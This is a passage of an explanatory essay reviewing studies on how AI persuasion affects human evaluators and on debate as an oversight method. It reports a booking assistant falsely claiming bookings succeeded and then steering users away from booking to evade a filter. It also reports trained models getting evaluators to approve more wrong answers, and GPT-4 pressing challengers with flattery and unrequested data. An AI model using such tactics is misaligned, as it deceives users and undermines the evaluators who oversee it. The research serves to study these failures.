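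Harmful persuasion can succeed with a tiny average effect if only gullible people receive the bad advice. Suppose 2 percent of people are gullible and bad advice raises their approval rate from 50 to 90 percent, while everyone else gets the same advice as before. Average approval then rises by only 0.8 points, about as much as a presidential advertisement moves voting intentions in a survey.

The experiment can't show how many real users would reward such advice, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users do it. The result also applies only partly to paid evaluators. As Williams and colleagues point out, an AI usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. This protects evaluators somewhat less if they chat with the AI before rating it.

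Filtering the training data helped in some scenarios. When a second AI removed conversations it judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But it then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to catch.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Talking with an AI lets an evaluator ask about weak points, but it also gives the AI more chances to argue. *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a paper by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, examined what happened when professionals tried to check GPT-4's work this way. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from people at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in.

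When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first added more supporting statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it combined claims about its credibility with logical arguments and appeals to teamwork. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* describes GPT-4 flooding users with data and analyses they hadn't asked for. Apart from the flattery, this is almost the opposite of sycophancy.

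Walsh counts 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. The smaller number may include only those who tried to check the AI's work. More importantly, none of these accounts reports how often consultants accepted a wrong recommendation, so the study is good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote when challenged but weak evidence of whether its replies persuaded anyone. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, also doubts that the task had a correct answer and points out that the AI dates from 2023.

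An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers did measure accuracy. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave BCG consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Some GPT-4 users may have skipped checking its output to save effort, so persuasive argument may not explain the whole difference.

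### Debaters who answer each other

The people in all these experiments dealt with one AI and had nobody to point out its mistakes. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) added an opposing AI in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions from the same collection as the reading task, but hid the passage from the human judges. Two AI debaters that could read the passage argued for opposite answers, and software marked which of their quotations came from it.

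Judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had no help. When they heard from only one AI, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right about 78 percent of the time. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive, partly by using best-of-n sampling to pick the argument most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate, probably because the debater with the right answer has better quotations to use and can point out what the other side left out.

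Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found a similar result with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent of the time after hearing from one adviser. Compared with GPT-4, a weaker debater, the skilled humans made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when there was only one adviser. Humans and GPT-4 differ in more than skill, but this is the best evidence that greater persuasive skill can help or harm judges depending on whether somebody argues back.

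Debate also failed to help human judges in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Alicia Parrish and colleagues. The judges read arguments for two competing answers, followed by one round of counter-arguments, and did about as well as people who saw no arguments. One round may have been too short to expose a misleading argument, and the judges had little time.

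Later studies have tried debate on other subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate claims about COVID-19, on which many people already had strong views. Judges were about 10 percent more accurate after debates than after advice from one AI, but those who were sceptical of mainstream accounts improved less. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate was better than a single adviser on all of them, but it was reliably better than having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see.

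That last result limits how much debate can help with very capable AI. If evaluators can't follow a proof, they need someone to explain where it fails, and a verified quotation may not be enough.

### A rival, the source text, time and tests

In the debates run by Michael, Khan and their colleagues, judges were about 10 points more accurate when they heard two opposing advisers than when they heard only one. Evaluators who compare two AI answers in the ordinary way don't get this benefit, because neither answer criticises the other.

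Access to the source text helped less than we might expect. Wen's evaluators had the full passage, yet only 57 to 59 percent of their verdicts were correct before the AI's training. Khan's judges saw only quotations, and with one AI adviser they were right about 78 percent of the time. The two studies used different people, AI systems and procedures, so the comparison is rough. But Khan's judges could see at once which quotations were real, while Wen's evaluators had to search the passage to catch an invented one and might not have had time.

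Short time limits probably explain much of the reading result. Groups of three to five people with no time limit established the correct answers to these questions, so careful readers can usually work them out. None of these experiments gave some evaluators three minutes and others thirty to judge the same persuasive wrong answers. If thirty minutes restored evaluators' accuracy, developers could fix the problem by paying them for more time.

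Tests helped the programmers, who approved fewer wrong answers than the readers did, both before and after training. But they still approved almost half of the trained AI's wrong programs, because their few simple tests missed the errors. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per puzzle, and a developer who ran all of them would have caught every program that Wen and colleagues counted as wrong. How much of an answer someone actually checks therefore matters more than whether they could check it in principle.

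### Comparing evaluators with voters

The effects on evaluators look enormous beside campaign effects, but the studies count different things:

| Comparison | What changed | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact near a general election, against none | Vote choice | 0.13 |
| Chatbot on college fees, against an unrelated video | Support for a policy | about 13 |
| Claude arguing for a wrong quiz answer, against working alone | Wrong answers chosen | 15.1 |
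| AI after training, against the same AI before it | Wrong programs approved | 18.3 |
| AI after training, against the same AI before it | Wrong reading answers approved | 23.5 to 24.1 |

The first three rows compare a persuader with no persuader. The last two compare a better persuader with a worse one, so they test the ceiling argument more directly. If the audience sets the limit, the better persuader should gain very little. This is roughly true of presidential advertisements, the best of which did only slightly better than the average one. But the better persuader gained more than that with these evaluators, who had no settled view about the story and no time to read it.

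The increases are also far larger than the 3-point bias in the selection argument's example. Each of the two reading results is an increase of about 1.0 in log-odds, compared with 0.12 for that bias. This is consistent with the selection argument, because many small biases can add up when quality has almost no weight in the reward.

Approving a wrong answer is different from changing a belief that matters to someone. Wen's evaluators were counted as approving an answer if they were more than 50 percent confident in it. They earned more for being right, so most of them probably believed their verdicts at the time, and after the model was trained, more of them said they were 100 percent sure of wrong answers to the reading questions. But these were beliefs about details in a story, and nobody asked about them again a week later, so we can't infer much from the 24-point increase about how many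 people an AI could convert to a political cause. An evaluator comparing two answers may also choose one without believing everything in it, so a developer could collect bad ratings from people whose beliefs never changed.

The most useful study would measure how often evaluators approve wrong answers from a current commercial model before and after its normal training, with the AI and the reward model both seeing the whole task. No published study seems to have done this. Researchers also haven't kept training an AI against fresh human verdicts to find out where approval of its wrong answers stops rising. Wen's evaluators still rejected 30 to 35 percent of the trained AI's wrong reading answers and about half of its wrong programs. Nobody knows whether more training would have lowered those rates.
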